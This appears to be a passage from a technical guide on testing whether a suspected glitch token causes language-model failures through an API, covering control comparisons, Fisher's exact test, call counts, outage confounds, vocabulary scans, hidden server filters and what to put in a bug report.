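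Adding a space changes the text as well as the tokens, so the tester also needs to add one to the common word. The tester would compare " davidjl" with " david jl" and " michael" with " mich ael". If the space stops the failure for the suspect name and makes no difference for the common one, the original token is a likely cause. If the failure continues, the token could still be the cause, as the GlitchPatch tests showed.

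The comparison model should be as similar as possible apart from its tokenizer, as GPT-4 Turbo was in the tests of Chinese spam tokens. A model from another company also differs in its training data, filters and default settings. The evidence for a bad token is much stronger if a second model with the original's tokenizer also fails and the comparison model doesn't.

If the model gives an invented name with the schema and a blank reply without it, the schema's mask was probably blocking an early end token. If the wrong name remains after the schema is removed, the schema probably didn't cause it.

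### How many calls are enough

Model replies vary, so the tester needs to make several calls with each version. The failure that prompted the investigation shouldn't count, because it is the reason the tester chose the string.

In the Opus 5 tests by Austin’s Nerdy Things, the prompt "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" produced a refusal stop in all 12 calls. With "Blacksmith" instead, none of 12 did. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a split would be if the word made no difference. In that case, the 12 refusals could have fallen on any 12 of the 24 calls with equal probability, and the number of ways to choose them is

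$$\binom{24}{12} = 2{,}704{,}156.$$

Only one of these puts every refusal on the Cartographer prompt, and only one puts them all on the Blacksmith prompt. A two-sided test counts both, so

$$p = \frac{2}{2{,}704{,}156} \approx 7 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 7 in 10 million. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the test doesn't show why the word matters. The refusals also stopped when the blogger removed the number 447 and kept "Cartographer", so the word can't have been a bad token that failed wherever it appeared.

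A clear result needs far fewer calls than this. If one version always fails and the other never does, the probabilities are:

| Calls with each version | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.0000007 |

If one version fails on every call and the other never fails, four calls with each are enough to meet the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. If failures are only occasional, you need more calls. With 12 calls each, four failures against none gives a $p$ of 0.09, and five against none gives 0.04.

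A run without failures also leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of 24 calls without a failure is $(1-r)^{24}$. This chance drops to 5% when $r$ is about 12%, so the blogger's 24 calls with the messaging prompt couldn't rule out lower rates. By the same standard, ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 calls without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

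### Repeats that are not independent

These calculations assume that one call's result doesn't affect the chances for the next, but an outage violates that assumption. Suppose a tester makes 12 calls with the suspect string while the server is faulty, then 12 with a common word after the provider fixes it. All 12 calls with the string could fail and all 12 with the common word succeed, giving the same tiny $p$ even though the string didn't cause the failures.

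Sending the two versions in random order helps because an outage then affects both. Waiting ten minutes between calls would not have helped during OpenAI's Structured Outputs malfunction of December 2024, which lasted almost 50 hours. Repeating the test on another day also guards against a fault that comes and goes.

At temperature 0, the same prompt usually produces the same reply even when the service works, and a cache might return a stored copy. Twelve identical replies may therefore be no better evidence than one. Using 12 differently worded prompts, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, shows whether the failure depends on the string or on a particular sentence.

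### Scanning a whole vocabulary

A tester who tries every token will see some fail by chance. If ordinary tokens fail in 0.1% of calls, one pass through a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens produces about 200 false alarms. Land and Bartolo confirmed about that many under-trained tokens in some models.

Repeating only the flagged tokens removes nearly all false alarms at little cost. Three repeats of 200 tokens take 600 calls, compared with 200,000 for the first pass. The drawback is that a strict rule also discards tokens that really do fail, but only some of the time:

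| Rule after the first failure | False alarms expected | Found if a token fails in 90% of calls | Found if it fails in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat | 200 | 90% | 50% |
| Fails one repeat | 0.2 | 81% | 25% |
| Fails at least two of three repeats | 0.0006 | 87% | 25% |
| Fails all three repeats | 0.0000002 | 66% | 6% |

Requiring two failures in three repeats is the best of these rules for most purposes, because stricter rules eliminate almost no additional false alarms but miss many more real failures.

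These figures depend on the repeats failing independently of each other. Suppose the 0.1% comes entirely from one short outage that covers 400 of the 200,000 calls and makes half of them fail. The first pass still produces 200 false alarms. If the program repeats each failed call immediately, while the outage continues, each repeat has a 50% chance of failing, and about 25 ordinary tokens would fail all three repeats. Running the repeats the next day would remove these false alarms.

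Repeats also can't remove a mistake in the test, such as a quotation mark that always merges with the token beside it.

### What an API caller can't rule out

Even a perfect series of comparisons doesn't prove that a token lacked training. The caller can't inspect the embeddings or the training data, and Jang and colleagues found pairs of well-trained tokens that failed when combined. The caller can reasonably conclude that a particular string, split in a particular way, fails on a particular version of a model, though the split is only an estimate if the tokenizer is closed.

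The model may change during the tests. Requesting a dated version is safer than requesting a general name, but it doesn't freeze the software around the model. OpenAI used to return a "system_fingerprint" that helped callers notice changes on its servers, but it has deprecated that field. It has also deprecated the "seed" setting, which was meant to make sampling repeatable, though OpenAI never guaranteed that it would. A caller can check for changes by running a few ordinary prompts with known results alongside every series of tests. If those results change too, the suspect string probably isn't the reason.

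A different model may also answer without the caller noticing. Anthropic lets developers set up an automatic retry on a second model after a refusal, so a suspect prompt could appear to work even though the first model refused it. The model name in the saved response should show which model answered.

Hidden filters are harder to detect. A server can remove text before the model receives it, withhold some of the model's output, or add instructions. An input token count that is too low suggests that text was removed, and an output token count much larger than the visible text suggests reasoning or withheld output. Neither count shows what the missing text was. Chat websites are worse for testing than an API because they add a system prompt and sometimes personal notes, and they don't show token counts.

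### A useful bug report

OpenAI asks people who contact its support team for the model, the error message and code, the request data and headers, and the time with its time zone. OpenAI and Anthropic both attach an ID to each request, which OpenAI puts in the response headers. On Anthropic's service for Amazon's cloud, a response has two IDs, and Anthropic's support team needs the one called "request-id". The caller should remove API keys and private text before posting any of this publicly.

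A report of a suspected token failure should also give the string's exact bytes. For example, " davidjl" is `20 64 61 76 69 64 6A 6C` in hexadecimal, and the initial `20` is a space that a forum might delete. The report should include the token IDs if the tokenizer is public. Otherwise, it should give the input token counts for a prompt with one copy of the string and for the same prompt with eleven copies.

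Most of the forum reports lack this comparison. A developer might write that the suspect string gave blank replies in 12 of 12 calls and " michael" gave them in 0 of 12. The report would add that the calls ran in random order between 14:00 and 14:20 UTC, with retries off, temperature 1, no schema and no system prompt. Including results for the split string and for a second tokenizer, and one raw response from each version, would let the provider's engineers repeat the test and look up the token IDs that the caller can't see.
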